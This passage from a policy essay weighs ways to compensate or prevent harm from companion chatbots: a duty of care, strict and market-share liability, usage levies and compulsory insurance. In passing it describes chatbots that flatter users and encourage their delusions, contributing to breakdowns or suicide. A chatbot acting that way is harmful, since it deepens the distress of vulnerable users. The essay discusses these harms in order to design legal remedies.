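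Families already sue chatbot companies for negligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further and create a specific duty to protect minors. Companies would have to show they meet it by testing their chatbots and publishing the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests. Fraser and colleagues want a general duty for companion chatbots that isn't limited to children or to a list of known harms; a list written in 2023 would probably have left out sycophancy.

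The main objection is that the duty is too vague for companies to know in advance what satisfies it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, criticises chatbot bills for "nebulous definitions of 'harm'" and prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. She also opposes legal time limits and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules. The concern about vagueness is reasonable, since a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sad. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of adequate precautions and updating them each year.

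A duty of care can address diffuse harm only if a regulator enforces it. A regulator can fine a company for failing to test an update even if nobody can prove an injury, while a family seeking damages still has to prove causation.

Stricter liability wouldn't change this. The People-First Chatbot Bill would make a company liable for injuries even if it had "exercised all reasonable care", so families wouldn't have to argue about how careful it was. But the company would be liable only for an injury "it caused a user", so a family would still lose if there were only a 4.8% chance that the company caused the injury.

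### Market-share liability

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of any damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have supplied the pills.

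Sindell knew what kind of product she blamed, but not which company had made it. In chatbot cases, the user's account usually shows which chatbot was involved, and the dispute is over whether the chatbot caused the injury, which market shares don't help to settle.

They could matter for someone who used several chatbots. Suppose a woman proves that flattery from companion chatbots caused her breakdown, but can't prove which of the three she used was responsible. If a $1 million award were split by market share, companies with 60%, 30% and 10% of the market would pay $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000. But her account records might show that she spent nearly all her time with the smallest company's chatbot, and it would be strange to ignore this.

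The main objection is that chatbots aren't interchangeable. DES from different companies had the same formula, so dividing the damages by market share was roughly fair. But one companion chatbot may challenge a user's delusions while another encourages them. If both companies paid according to their market share, being more careful wouldn't reduce what a company owed.

### Levies

A levy is a charge per user or per hour of use that goes into a public fund. The fund could pay for crisis services, population studies or compensation, and a government could collect the levy without deciding whether a chatbot caused a particular death. The United States taxes vaccines in a similar way, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The money compensates people with recognised vaccine injuries, who don't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault.

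The vaccine fund can do this because it has a list of injuries that plausibly follow vaccination, with a time limit for each. No such list exists for chatbots, so a chatbot levy would be easier to spend on services and research than on compensation.

The main objection is that nobody knows how large the levy should be. Suppose a government values each death at $5 million, an invented figure. If a chatbot with 100 million users raises the suicide rate by 5%, the 700 extra deaths a year cost $3.5 billion, or $35 per user. If the true rise is 1%, the right levy is $7, and if there is no rise, it is zero. A government that guessed too high would make a useful product more expensive, and might end free access for people who can't afford to pay.

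A flat levy also gives a company no reason to improve its chatbot, because the company pays the same per user either way. The rate could instead fall when the chatbot gives fewer dangerous replies in independent tests. This would reward real improvements, but companies would also try to do well on the tests without making their chatbots safer.

The EU already charges a small fee based on use. Services that the Commission designates under the DSA pay it annually, and the amount depends on their user numbers. The money funds supervision, and none of it goes to people the services have harmed. Tech Jack Solutions puts the maximum at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income. A company with a net income of $1 billion would therefore pay at most $500,000, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

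### Compulsory insurance

A company can pay damages only if it has the money. Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits in January 2026, and its owner filed for bankruptcy nine months later, citing potential legal liabilities as one reason. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's technology, which is at most a dollar per monthly user. Anyone with a new claim may have to compete with the company's other creditors, while the technology stays in use under the new licence.

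Governments could require chatbot companies to buy liability insurance before they release a product, just as most countries require drivers to be insured. Insurers could base premiums on hours of use and users' ages, and charge less for a chatbot that did well in an audit. A small company that can't afford to pay for a disaster would then have a reason to prevent one, because it would pay for the risk every year in its premium.

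But insurers would first need to estimate the losses, and they have the same poor data as everyone else. They might refuse to cover companion chatbots, or charge so much that only the largest companies could afford coverage. Published usage figures would help, but insurers would also need several years of claims data.

Insurance also pays only when the insured company is legally liable. If all 14,700 families lose in court, the insurer pays nothing, and the premium will reflect only the dramatic cases that claimants can win. A government could instead collect a levy every month while people were using the chatbot. If Character.AI had paid ten cents a month for each of 20 million users, the fund would have received $24 million a year, which would have remained available after the bankruptcy.
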